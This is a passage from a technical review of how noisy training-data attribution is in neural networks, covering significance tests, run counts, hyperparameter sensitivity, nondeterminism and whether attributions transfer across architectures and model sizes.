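| MNIST, new initial weights | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.363 | 0.003 |
| MNIST, new batches | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10, new initial weights | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.587 | 0.356 |
| CIFAR-10, new batches | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.517 | 0.236 |

If no image had any influence, a correct test would give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5. The CIFAR-10 figures for leave-one-out retraining are therefore what we would expect if the test had detected nothing. (The paper's complete list of results has 0.623 instead of 0.487 for new batches on CIFAR-10, without explanation, but both figures are far from significant.) These results support the suspicion that Karthikeyan and Søgaard's near-zero correlations for leave-one-out were mostly noise.

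The exception is MNIST with new batches. Nguyen and colleagues concluded from the mean of 0.025 that almost every training image consistently influenced almost every test image, and that initial weights are the larger source of noise. But all of these runs started from the same initial weights, and a training image could have a consistent effect with those weights and the opposite effect with others.

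The problem seemed worse in larger models. With only the batches changed, a vision transformer, a larger image network, had mean p-values of 0.786 on MNIST and 0.777 on CIFAR-10, and stable pairs were "practically non-existent". Nguyen and colleagues blame the model's complexity, but unlike the small networks, it had also been pretrained. It classified 89% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly after fine-tuning on only 500 images, so any one of those 500 may have had little effect on it. Their evidence that one extra layer matters is weaker still. They compare a p-value of 0.370 for a three-layer network with 0.025 for the two-layer one, but in their full results the first is for new initial weights and the second is for new batches. With new initial weights for both, the figures are 0.370 and 0.331.

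Stable pairs existed in every experiment with a convolutional network, but they were usually rare. Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only for such pairs. They also tested the attribution methods on these pairs alone, which removes much of the noise in the effect itself. The average scores agreed with leave-one-out retraining better than they did over all pairs, but the correlation was still weak, so the estimators had errors of their own. The estimators tracked the effect of one extra training step on an image much better than the effect of leaving the image out of training.

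Gradient cosine is steadier than the effect it estimates. On MNIST with new initial weights, its mean p-value was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for leave-one-out. Nguyen and colleagues call this overconfident. A user who saw only the cosine scores could not tell that the measured influence was so uncertain.

### Why 2,500 differences are not 2,500 observations

The $T^2$ in the t-test treats the 2,500 differences as independent, but they can't be, because each model appears in 50 of them. If one run without the image happens to end with a high loss, its five checkpoints raise 250 differences at once.

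Suppose the 50 models on each side were independent, each with loss variance $\sigma^2$. The average difference would have a variance of $2\sigma^2/50$, but the formula gives $2\sigma^2/2{,}500$. This makes $t$ about seven times too large, so an image with no influence would pass the 5% test about 78% of the time. Checkpoints from neighboring epochs of one run are also very similar. If five of them carry no more information than one, each side effectively has only ten independent models, and the false-positive rate rises to about 90%.

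A second problem has the opposite effect, making $t$ too small. Nguyen and colleagues used the same ten sets of initial weights with and without each image. A set that leads to a high loss in one case probably does so in the other, so this variation cancels out of the average difference. But the formula calculates variance by comparing every run with every other, so the variance still includes it. The CIFAR-10 mean of 0.692 suggests that this problem was serious there, since the inflated sample size alone would have pushed the mean below 0.1 even if no image had any influence.

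The 250,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 images aren't independent tests, because they all use the same few full-data models. An unusual set of ten runs can shift the results for many pairs together. This might explain why the mean p-value for MNIST rose from 0.058 to 0.714 and then fell to 0.374 as the training set grew from 30 to 180 images.

A sounder test would treat each training run as one observation: average the run's five checkpoints, subtract the loss with the image from the loss without it for each starting point, and test the ten differences. The published p-values are best treated as a rough guide. The mean p-value of 0.025 for MNIST is weak evidence that nearly every image matters, because even if the runs are independent, the inflated sample size could produce a mean of 0.04 to 0.09 when no image has any influence. The large p-values don't prove that influence is absent, either. Nguyen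 and colleagues' observation that the standard deviation of $\tau$ often exceeded its typical size is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on the number of independent observations. However, it concerns distributional attribution, and an image could still have a definite effect within one run.

### How many runs it takes to see an effect

A standard calculation shows how many runs a proper test would need. Suppose that removing some data changes the average behavior by $d$, and that the behavior varies between runs with standard deviation $s$. If we train $n$ models with the data and $n$ without it, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$.

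A test at the 5% level requires a difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. To clear that bar 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting $d = (1.96+0.84)\,s\sqrt{2/n}$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n \approx 15.7\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2 \text{ runs per arm}$$

With $s = 0.05$ and $d = 0.01$, this is about 392 runs with the data and another 392 without it. Halving the effect quadruples the number of runs. Testing 50,000 examples one by one at the 5% level would produce about 2,500 false positives even if none of them had an effect. A threshold strict enough to prevent this would raise the number of runs in each group from 392 to about 1,640.

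Reusing each seed in both arms can reduce the number of runs needed. If the paired results have a correlation of $r$, the number of runs is multiplied by $1-r$, so a correlation of 0.9 would reduce 392 runs to about 39. The saving disappears if removing the data changes training so much that runs with the same seed no longer give correlated results.

The noise-to-signal ratios above give a rough estimate of how many runs real training data would require. If effects add up, each of $N$ examples contributes about a quarter of its squared effect to the variance between random halves. For an example of typical influence, $(s/d)^2$ is then about $\lambda N/4$, which implies roughly 670,000 runs per arm for a CIFAR-10 image, 37,000 for a QNLI example and 7,000 for a WikiText-2 passage. These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates at best. The most influential examples need far fewer runs, and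 an image with 20 times the typical effect would need about 1,700 per arm.

If 100 typical CIFAR-10 images all push the behavior the same way, their combined effect is 100 times as large, so testing them as a group cuts the number of runs needed 10,000-fold, to about 67. Training on random halves of the data also takes far fewer runs than testing one image at a time, because every run provides evidence about every image. With random halves, about 1.7 million runs in total would be enough for all 50,000 typical images. Ilyas, Park and colleagues used 300,000 runs for their datamodels, which is within a factor of six of that.

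Some behaviors that matter for safety vary between runs much more than ordinary performance does. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B on arithmetic puzzles 20 times, using reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions. The share of puzzles solved ranged from 34% to 49% across runs, while the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%.

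For 20 normally distributed results, a range that wide implies a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. Detecting a 10-point effect of some training data on these admissions would require about 47 runs per arm. With five runs per arm, which is more than is typical in attribution research, the effect would have to exceed 30 points to be detected. Testing each model on more puzzles wouldn't solve this, because it only measures the same few models more precisely. Feng and colleagues therefore treat the training run, rather than the individual answer, as their main unit of analysis.

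### Damping and other settings

More runs don't correct an estimator's systematic errors, some of which come from settings that users rarely examine. The best-known is the damping constant in influence functions. The influence formula divides by the curvature of the loss in each direction, so a direction with curvature 0.0001 counts 10,000 times as much as one with curvature 1. Nearly flat directions can therefore dominate the score, even though the gradients along them may be mostly noise. Adding a damping constant of 0.01 to both curvatures cuts the ratio to about 100. With very strong damping, the formula ranks examples in the same order as the gradient dot product.

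*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested such settings across several methods, using two image classifiers and GPT-2. In one case, raising the damping constant from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS of influence functions. The best settings differed between datasets. Scores from the fifth epoch were the most accurate for a small MNIST network but worked poorly for a larger network that classified CIFAR images.

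Settings also interact. Park and colleagues found that keeping more gradient dimensions in TRAK sometimes made it less accurate. Wang and colleagues traced this to damping. TRAK did badly with many dimensions and little damping, but the extra dimensions helped when the damping was well chosen.

Finding good settings normally requires an accuracy measure such as the LDS, and therefore a lot of retraining. Wang and colleagues propose a way to choose the damping constant that needs only the trained model's gradients. It usually came close to the best value in their tests, although the theory behind it relies on assumptions that don't always hold. The method doesn't cover other settings, so two analysts with the same trained model can still get different lists if they choose different checkpoints, and neither list would show the problem.

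### Using the formula for the wrong optimizer

Methods that follow influence through training usually assume plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but developers mostly train large models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares and uses them to scale each step. Removing an example therefore changes these averages as well as the current step, and the SGD formula leaves out the effect of the changed averages on later steps.

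Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, derived a version for AdamW and compared the two. They measured the true effects by repeating training with one example removed from one step and everything else held fixed. This removes nearly all of the seed noise, so the remaining errors come from the estimators. The table gives each estimator's rank correlation with the true effects.

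| Model | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.0001 | 0.122 | 0.511 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Matching the formula to the optimizer roughly doubled the correlation for both language models, and the mistake this corrected has nothing to do with seeds. However, at the highest learning rate in the table, even the AdamW formula was nearly useless.

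This is because both formulas assume that a small change has a linear effect at every step. Larger steps make this approximation worse, and its errors add up over the rest of training. Deng and colleagues found that accuracy was nearly perfect for examples seen just before the end of a run and declined for earlier ones. Errors from rounding and other hardware effects were small by comparison. The largest model they tested had about a billion parameters, and removing an example from one step is a smaller change than removing it from the whole dataset.

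### Which prompts measure the behavior

An attribution score also depends on the prompts that define the behavior. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* scored the same 200 fine-tuning examples for one model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with different sets of prompts. The behavior was refusal, which the study summarized with a simple linear model of the network's internal features. Training noise can't explain any disagreement between the sets of scores, because there was only one trained model.

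Rankings of the fine-tuning examples were similar for two large sets of harmful prompts, one with 5,326 prompts and the other with 3,986. The rank correlation was 0.862, and the two rankings shared 40 of their top 50 examples. But the sets had many prompts in common, so rankings from two independent sets would probably be less similar. When half of the prompts were harmless, the correlation with the harmful-only rankings fell to between 0.63 and 0.72.

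The mixed set of prompts also changed what an analyst would conclude about the fine-tuning data. Half of the fine-tuning examples taught the model to refuse harmful requests, and half taught it to comply with harmless ones. The gap between the two groups' influence scores was 0.72 standard deviations with the mixed prompts, but only 0.08 to 0.25 with the harmful ones. A larger sample would reduce chance differences between two sets of harmful prompts. It wouldn't make them agree with a mixed set, because refusing harmful requests and telling harmful requests from harmless ones are different behaviors that can come from different training examples.

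## Why does training twice on the same data give different answers?

Each training step starts from the weights the earlier steps produced, so a difference at any step affects every later one. A new seed introduces large differences from the start, but in many networks a rounding error is enough to make two runs diverge. The resulting models usually perform about equally well overall but disagree on particular cases, and most attributions explain a model's behavior on particular cases.

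### Timing

An example's effect depends on what the model has already learned and on what it learns afterwards. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, and each training step moves the weight halfway toward the current example's target. The target is 1 for example A and 0 for example B. If A comes first, the weight goes to 0.5 and then back to 0.25. If B comes first, the weight stays at 0 and then goes to 0.5. Without A, the weight would end at 0, so A's influence on the final weight is 0.25 when A comes first and 0.5 when it comes second.

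*f-INE* tests this by training a small network twice on part of MNIST, with the same images in the same order except that the first two images of class 1 are swapped. The image that originally came first got a high influence score in that run and a much lower score when it came later. The test covers only one pair of images. The swap also changed every later training step, so some of the drop may come from the second run producing a different model.

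This effect is the opposite of the one in the single-weight model, where A mattered more when it came last. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) also write in *Position* that later training data has more influence on behavior. The two claims are compatible because "influence" can mean different things. A late example can have more effect on the final weights because no later training undoes it. But a method that credits examples with drops in loss, as TracIn does, tends to favor early examples because the loss usually falls fastest at the start. Biderman and colleagues add that the answer depends on what the method holds fixed. If it averages over many reshuffled runs, no example is consistently early or late, so the score does not reflect timing.

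### Redundancy

Now suppose the training data is two identical copies of example A, and the test case's target is also 1. If the loss is the squared distance from 1, the test loss starts at 1, then falls to 0.25 after the first copy and to about 0.06 after the second. The every-step version of TracIn assigns a credit of 0.75 to the earlier copy and 0.19 to the later one. A new shuffle that reverses the order of the copies also swaps their credits.

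In leave-one-out retraining, removing either copy has the same effect: the final loss rises from 0.06 to 0.25, an increase of 0.19. If both are removed, the loss stays at 1, which is 0.94 higher than with both present and two and a half times the sum of the separate effects.

Karthikeyan and Søgaard make the same point with a drawing of a classifier that separates two groups of points. Each group has a pair of triangles near the decision boundary. Erasing one triangle hardly moves the boundary, because the other keeps it in place, but erasing both changes the boundary completely. Redundancy like this creates near-ties, which timing or noise can break differently in each run. It doesn't make reruns disagree on its own, because it can occur even when the loss is convex and every run reaches the same solution.

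They suggest that every-step TracIn could favor whichever of the twin triangles the model saw earlier, while methods that compare gradients at shared checkpoints would score both about equally. They did not measure this, but it fits their finding that a new data order changed every-step TracIn's top scores far more than the checkpoint version's.

When the training data contains hundreds of near copies of an example, removing any one of them may have a much smaller effect than changing the seed. Which copy ranks highest then depends mostly on chance, even if the copies together have a large and consistent effect. Merging near copies before ranking them would avoid this problem.

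### Many solutions

Models that end up in different valleys of the loss surface can be equally accurate but compute different functions. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) illustrates this with two classifiers that have the same test accuracy but different decision boundaries.

The most detailed measurements come from *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023), which trained an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. Results for individual images were far less predictable, with one test image classified correctly in 36% of the runs and another in 61%.

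The errors were also close to independent. If they were fully independent, 21.97% of runs would get both of those images right, and the observed figure was 21.83%. Runs that scored in the top quarter on one half of the test images were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half. So the runs were about equally good but failed on different images. Jordan also proves that, under a condition such classifiers roughly satisfy, two runs disagree about as often as each one is wrong, which here would be on about 560 of the 10,000 test images.

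This matters when someone asks which training data made a model misclassify the 36% image. In more than a third of reruns, the model classifies that image correctly. An accurate list of the responsible training data for one of those runs explains a correct answer, and there is no reason to expect it to match the list for a run that got the image wrong.

Repeated training runs are usually equally good, but Jordan found real differences in quality when training was short, when the test images came from a different source than the training images, and when a large version of BERT was fine-tuned. Tests for dangerous behavior often use prompts unlike the training data, so reruns may differ more on these tests than they do in ordinary accuracy.

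### Small differences grow

A tiny change can send a training run to a different solution. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, then repeated the run exactly, except that they changed one initial weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent, which for a typical weight is a change in the tenth decimal place. After three passes through the data, one model had an accuracy of 41% and the other 31%, though both ended at about 90%.

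They then trained 100 models for each source of randomness, keeping all the others fixed, and counted how often pairs of models disagreed.

| What differed between runs | Test images on which two models disagreed |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | 10.7% |
| Data order | 10.6% |
| Random cropping and flipping of images | 10.7% |
| Rounding on the graphics processor | 10.5% |
| One initial weight, by one bit | 10.6% |
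| All the usual sources together | 10.7% |

The size of the original difference hardly mattered, because training enlarged all differences to about the same level. The one-bit change didn't alter any predictions in a linear model, but the instability returned when one hidden layer was added.

The effect isn't always this strong. On MNIST, a one-bit change produced 0.30% disagreement, compared with 0.56% for all sources together. Jordan reproduced the one-bit result on CIFAR-10 but found that it depends on how long the network trains. This may be why Karthikeyan and Søgaard, who used small networks on easy tasks, found that a new data order changed most gradient-based scores less than new initial weights did. These instability studies compared predictions and weights, not attributions, so they explain why lists can differ but don't predict by how much.

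In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied when during training a network is sensitive to small changes. They trained a network to a chosen point, copied it, slightly changed the copy's weights, and finished training both in exactly the same way. They then measured the loss along a straight line between the two sets of final weights. If the loss rises in the middle, the models are in different valleys of the loss landscape.

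Nudging a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce such a rise. The same kind of nudge had much less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through. By the halfway point, producing a rise took a nudge about a tenth the size of the initial weights. Reordering the neurons to match the two networks didn't remove the rise, which suggests that the models had learned different functions, although a better matching method might give a different result. Despite the paper's title, the gap between the runs did not grow exponentially, as it would in a textbook chaotic system.

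*New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) also describes a chaotic early phase followed by a calmer one. It found that a quantity built from the dot products between different examples' gradients changed a lot early in training and then settled. TracIn adds up similar dot products, so its scores probably depend on how many early checkpoints it includes.

Summers and Dinneen kept everything identical for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data, then let the randomness differ, and the final models varied almost as much as when it differed from the start. This seems to contradict what Kwok and colleagues found, but they nudged the weights only once, whereas Summers and Dinneen's runs received new randomness at every step after the 50th pass. Summers and Dinneen also measured the spread in accuracy, which can be large even among models in the same valley.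 A single nudge therefore seems to matter mainly at the start of training, while a different data order can matter for much longer.

Fine-tuning is usually far more stable because it starts from weights that are already past the chaotic phase. This supports the earlier explanation of why the seed mattered much less in two fine-tuned language models than in an image classifier trained from scratch. But more pretraining doesn't always make fine-tuning more stable. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT from several stages of pretraining, the most heavily pretrained version was the least stable on two of the five tasks.

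### Rounding and hardware

The seed doesn't control the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers, so rounding can differ between two runs that share a seed. *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang, Zhang et al., 2022) measured the effect of this on a standard image classifier trained on ImageNet. Two runs disagreed on 14.68% of test images when only rounding varied, and on 14.89% when only the seeds varied. Average accuracy was 76.6% in both cases. The same thing happens when pretraining language models. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), two runs with the same seed, code and settings still diverged.

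The variation in the 2022 study was largest for rare groups. In a classifier of celebrity photos, the standard deviation of accuracy on older people was up to 3.3 times that of overall accuracy. A harmful behavior that depends on a small amount of training data could vary similarly between runs, but the study didn't test that.

Rounding can also make a model's predictions depend on changes that shouldn't matter, such as the order of images within a batch. Zhuang and colleagues trained small networks on Google's TPU chips, which always add numbers in the same order and so repeat a run exactly. They put all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images into a single batch, so the order of the images had no mathematical effect on the total gradient. Shuffling the images still changed the final predictions, because it changed the order of the additions and therefore the rounding.

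Developers can prevent the variation by forcing every sum into a fixed order, but this slows training. In the 2022 tests, training this way took between 101% and 211% of the normal processor time for ten common image networks, and as much as 746% for one network with large filters on an older processor.

The slowdown from making training repeatable has since become more manageable for large language models. Much of it comes from attention, the part of the network that relates words to one another. In *DASH*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same attention gradient calculation ten times and found deviations of 0.0002 to 0.0005. A widely used program's repeatable mode removes these deviations but can cut the speed of that calculation by up to 37.9%. The researchers recovered part of the loss by rescheduling the work, which made the calculation up to 1.28 times as fast and a whole block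 of the network about 5% faster. Making other operations repeatable slows them only a little, so the slowdown for a full training run should be well below 37.9%.

Some developers already accept a loss of speed to make training repeatable. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4's training system is deterministic from end to end. Repeatable reinforcement learning also requires repeatable text generation, because the model writes its own training examples. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that making generation repeatable reduced throughput by about 61.5% in an early version and about 34% in a later one, which its developers extended to fully reproducible reinforcement learning.

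Repeating a run on different hardware is much harder. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU each generate different random numbers from the same seed. Conventional data loading can also change the batch order when the number of processors changes. The team wrote their own versions of random number generation and data loading, and used them to train a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. Anyone can replay every step of the training on consumer hardware and check that the results match bit for bit.

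Reproducible training ran 5.2 times slower than training with standard software on six machines, and 6.8 times slower on one, even though it used lower-precision numbers to save time. At the same precision as the standard software, it was about 12 times slower on one machine. An outside investigator could verify individual steps of such a run, but replaying all of it on one machine isn't feasible, so Donaghy and colleagues propose dividing the steps among many people.

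### What a fixed seed removes

On the same hardware and software, a fixed seed normally repeats the initial weights, the data order and dropout, so the model sees each example at the same point in training. Rounding can still vary, and training can amplify those small differences until the result is a different model. Deterministic arithmetic removes this variation. A rerun then repeats the same updates and produces the same model, and a deterministic attribution method returns the same list of training examples.

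That list is repeatable but still just as arbitrary. Another seed could have led to a different solution, and how redundant examples share credit still depends on the data order used in this run.

The sensitivity also returns when someone removes an example to test its influence, because removing one image changes the weights by far more than one bit. In the CIFAR-10 network that Summers and Dinneen studied, a deterministic run without the image would therefore probably disagree with the original run on about 10% of test images, almost regardless of which image was removed. Comparing the two runs correctly measures the removal's effect on that run, but most of the effect may have little to do with what the image shows.

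Ordinary software can make this worse, because shuffling 49,999 examples may produce a completely different order from shuffling 50,000, even with the same seed. To remove one example without changing anything else, an experimenter has to keep the original order and leave a gap where that example was.

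## Do explanations carry over to a similar architecture or another size?

The effects of whole data sources carry over well, but much less is known about the effects of single examples. Attribution scores computed on a small model can predict how a larger model responds to changes in its training data almost as well as scores computed on the larger model itself. The lists of influential examples could still differ quite a bit between the two models, and researchers have rarely compared them directly.

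### Accuracy in different architectures

An early study, *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020), tested influence functions in networks of different shapes. It compared each network's estimates with the results of retraining that network, but didn't compare the lists of influential training examples across architectures.

The study started with Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, and networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between estimated and measured influence was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. The correlation was also lower in deeper networks. Their loss surfaces curved more sharply, which makes the formula's linear approximation less accurate.

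For larger networks, Basu and colleagues took the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence on it. The table gives the rank correlation between these estimates and the results of retraining.

| Architecture | MNIST, weight decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | not tested | not tested |
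| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Accuracy fell with depth when the networks used weight decay, but weight decay hurt three of the five networks on CIFAR-10. The smaller differences mean little because a rank correlation over 40 images has a standard error of about 0.16. The gap between VGG13 and VGG14 on MNIST, for example, could easily be chance. The highest-loss image may also differ between architectures.

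Basu and colleagues continued training from the trained weights instead of starting again, so new initial weights can't explain the low correlations. The formula makes larger errors in some architectures than in others, which means two networks that rely on the same images could still get different lists.

### Whole data sources

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry trained language models with 40 to 760 million parameters on ten training sets, then measured their losses on six test sets. Some training sets came from a single kind of source, such as books, Wikipedia or scientific papers. Others were chosen by data selection methods, and one contained the texts that a method had rated most harmful to performance.

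Training sets that gave a 57-million-parameter model a low loss generally did the same for the 760-million-parameter model, although the small model used 175 times less computing power. The smallest model used 370 times less than the large one, and its losses still tracked the large model's on four test sets, but much less closely on the question-answering tests SQuAD and TriviaQA. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test, some small models did no better than guessing, yet their losses still rose and fell with the large model's.

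These correlations come from only ten training sets. With ten points, an observed correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.34 to 0.95. The training sets were also extremely different from one another, which makes agreement between models much easier to find.

To see why, suppose that each change in the training data shifts the losses of both models by a shared amount, which has a standard deviation of $c$ across changes. Each model's loss also has a separate variation, caused by its seed and architecture, with a standard deviation of $o$. The correlation between the two models' losses is then

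$$\rho = \frac{c^2}{c^2+o^2}$$

Suppose $o$ is 0.03. If switching between data sources typically moves the loss by 0.3, the correlation is 0.99. If adding or removing one document moves it by 0.003, the correlation is 0.01, even though the document has exactly the same effect on both models. Stable effects for whole sources are therefore consistent with unstable scores for single examples. Averaging over many runs would reduce the part of $o$ that comes from the seed, but not the part that comes from the architecture.

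The effects of removing large groups of training examples can also carry over to a network of another size. For four CIFAR-10 test images, Khaddaj and colleagues removed various groups of training images, such as up to 10% of the data or up to 75% of the test image's class. They trained a narrow ResNet and one with 64 times as many parameters, averaging eight models for each case. The two networks' margins in favor of the correct class rose and fell together.

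Differences in model size seem to matter more when choosing individual texts. Khaddaj and colleagues used scores from language models of three sizes to select training data for the largest. Scores from all three sizes beat random selection, but the benefit began to shrink when the scoring model's training compute fell to about a quarter of the large model's. They measured accuracy on two tasks, so this result isn't directly comparable with the correlations between losses.

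### Proxy models for attribution

A proxy model stands in for the model an analyst wants to explain and uses less compute. Khaddaj and colleagues computed TRAK scores with ResNets of different widths, averaging over eight models at each width. They then tested how well these scores predicted the widest network's behavior after retraining on random subsets of ImageNet.

The widest network's own scores had a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.21, and even the worst proxy reached 0.19. The paper describes the smallest proxy as 1,000 times smaller, but the parameter counts it lists, 242,000 and 181 million, differ by a factor of about 750. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell sharply only for proxies more than 1,000 times smaller than the target.

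This is good evidence that small proxies are useful for prediction, but very weak evidence that they produce the same list. If two sets of forecasts have correlations $r_1$ and $r_2$ with the same outcomes, their correlation with each other can be anywhere in the range

$$r_1r_2 \pm \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

When the subsets are random and all the same size, the correlation between two sets of forecasts equals the Pearson correlation between the underlying attribution scores. If we treat the LDS as an ordinary correlation, two sets of attribution scores with LDS values of 0.21 and 0.19 could have any correlation with each other from −0.92 to almost 1.

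Training noise lowers the LDS, so the scores may predict average behavior better than these values suggest. If noise limited even a perfect forecast to an LDS of 0.48, as it does for single CIFAR-10 runs, the two sets of scores would correlate with average behavior at about 0.44 and 0.40. Their correlation with each other could still be anywhere from −0.65 to almost 1.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, tested smaller changes in architecture. They computed TRAK scores with various proxies and used those scores to predict the behavior of 50 retrained copies of a target model. The targets were a ResNet-9 that tells cats from dogs, a six-layer Music Transformer that generates piano music, and GPT-2.

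| Target | Model used for the scores | Parameters relative to target | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | Same architecture | 1 | 0.324 |
| ResNet-9 | Wider | 1.57 | 0.324 |
| ResNet-9 | Narrower | 0.25 | 0.284 |
| ResNet-9 | Deeper | 2.28 | 0.277 |
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.099 |
| ResNet-9 | Plain convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.137 |
| Music Transformer | Same architecture, 6 layers | 1 | 0.458 |
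| Music Transformer | 3 layers | 0.52 | 0.448 |
| Music Transformer | 9 layers | 1.49 | 0.287 |
| GPT-2 | Same architecture | 1 | 0.169 |
| GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.165 |

Most modest changes in width or depth reduced accuracy only slightly, but going from six to nine layers in the Music Transformer reduced the LDS by more than a third. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it matters more for a proxy to share the target model's architecture family than its size. ResNet-18 doesn't fit this conclusion well, since it is also a residual network but did worse than a plain convolutional one.

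ResNet-18's low LDS doesn't prove that it relied on different images, either. The study didn't check ResNet-18's scores against retrained copies of that network, so TRAK may just have worked badly on it. The same is true of the nine-layer transformer.

When Zhang and colleagues trained proxies to imitate the target's outputs, the outputs became more similar but the LDS hardly changed. In another test, GPT-2 gave slightly more accurate scores before fine-tuning (0.182) than after it (0.161), even though it had not yet been trained on the fine-tuning data. Part of a proxy's success may therefore come from similarities between texts that many language models can detect, rather than from having learned in the same way as the target.

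### Comparing the lists themselves

Zhang and colleagues point out that the LDS can't show whether a proxy reproduces the attributions of one particular trained model. That requires comparing the attribution scores directly. Khaddaj and colleagues computed rank correlations between the scores from models of different sizes, but present them only as heatmaps in an appendix, without discussing the values. They also show several test images for which the most helpful and most harmful training images overlap a lot across model sizes.

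The examples for language models are harder to interpret. For SQuAD, the most helpful texts included an interview transcript for the smallest model, a quiz for the middle one and questions about city politics for the largest. All three contain questions and answers. But they were picked at random from the top of rankings of 80 million texts, so we can't tell from them whether the models' top-ranked texts overlap.

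Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, offer indirect evidence from four language models, including two sizes of OLMo2. For each model, they used influence functions to find the fine-tuning examples that affect whether it declines to answer unanswerable questions. They then changed those examples and retrained. Deleting them or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, but rewriting their responses changed the behavior much more than rewriting the responses in random examples did.

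The effects of rewriting the highest- and lowest-ranked examples differed between models, however. Rewriting the lowest-ranked examples could have a growing effect late in training, but in Gemma3-4B it didn't produce the largest final change. Luo and colleagues suggest that differences in the models' pretraining data may be responsible. Comparisons between model families can therefore mix the effects of architecture and pretraining data.

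Datamodels offer a cleaner comparison because they describe the average behavior of a training recipe. As Park and colleagues note, a given coefficient always refers to the same training example, whatever the architecture. *ModelDiff* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) uses this to compare recipes by the cosine similarity of their coefficients. On CIFAR-10, making a ResNet-9 narrower changed the coefficients less than training it with a lower learning rate and larger batches. On a bird classification task, a pretrained ResNet-50 was more similar to a pretrained ResNet-18 than to a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, so the rest of the recipe can evidently matter more than the number of layers.

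Recipes can also give the same answers for different reasons. Shah and colleagues looked for patterns in how two recipes used training data differently, then repeated the analysis using only test images on which the two usually agreed. Five of the six patterns they examined were almost unchanged, with cosine similarities above 0.97. A proxy that matches a model's predictions may therefore depend on different training examples.

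Some effects of single examples seem to carry over to other architectures. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, trained 4,000 models on random 70% subsets of CIFAR-100. They estimated each training image's influence on a test image as the difference in accuracy on the test image between models trained with and without the training image. They looked for pairs in which the network had memorized the training image and that image raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. The sets of such pairs were strongly correlated across architectures, though the architecture made some difference.

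These effects are far larger than the noise, since Feldman and Zhang's error formula gives a standard error of at most about 3.5 percentage points for 4,000 runs. But such pairs are rare: the researchers found 1,641 of them on ImageNet, involving only 2.9% of the test images. The two images looked alike in most pairs, so a training image seems most likely to matter across architectures when it is unusual and closely resembles the test image.

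Few studies have tested near-identical architectures. A good experiment would change only one thing, such as a layer, the width or the activation function, which determines how each unit responds to its input. It would then check whether the two architectures' lists agree as much as lists from reruns of the same architecture. Basu and colleagues tried two activation functions on Iris and found similar effects of depth and weight decay, but they measured only accuracy. Even recent work often uses a single model design. For example, *Under the Influence* (2026) studied influence functions only in GPT-2 models and leaves open whether its results apply to other architectures. It also used a single seed because of limited computing power.

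Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue that a ranking of documents is specific to the run that produced it, but a property that explains the ranking can be tested in other runs and on other data. They discuss an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues used scores from a model with 160 million parameters to reduce toxic language. Removing the top-scoring tenth of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%, but penalizing the most harmful passages within documents, about 2% of all tokens, reduced it 4- to 10-fold. Penalizing the same tokens also worked in models with up to a billion parameters. Matlin and colleagues caution that these larger models were trained on the same text, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a property would identify harmful passages in a new dataset.

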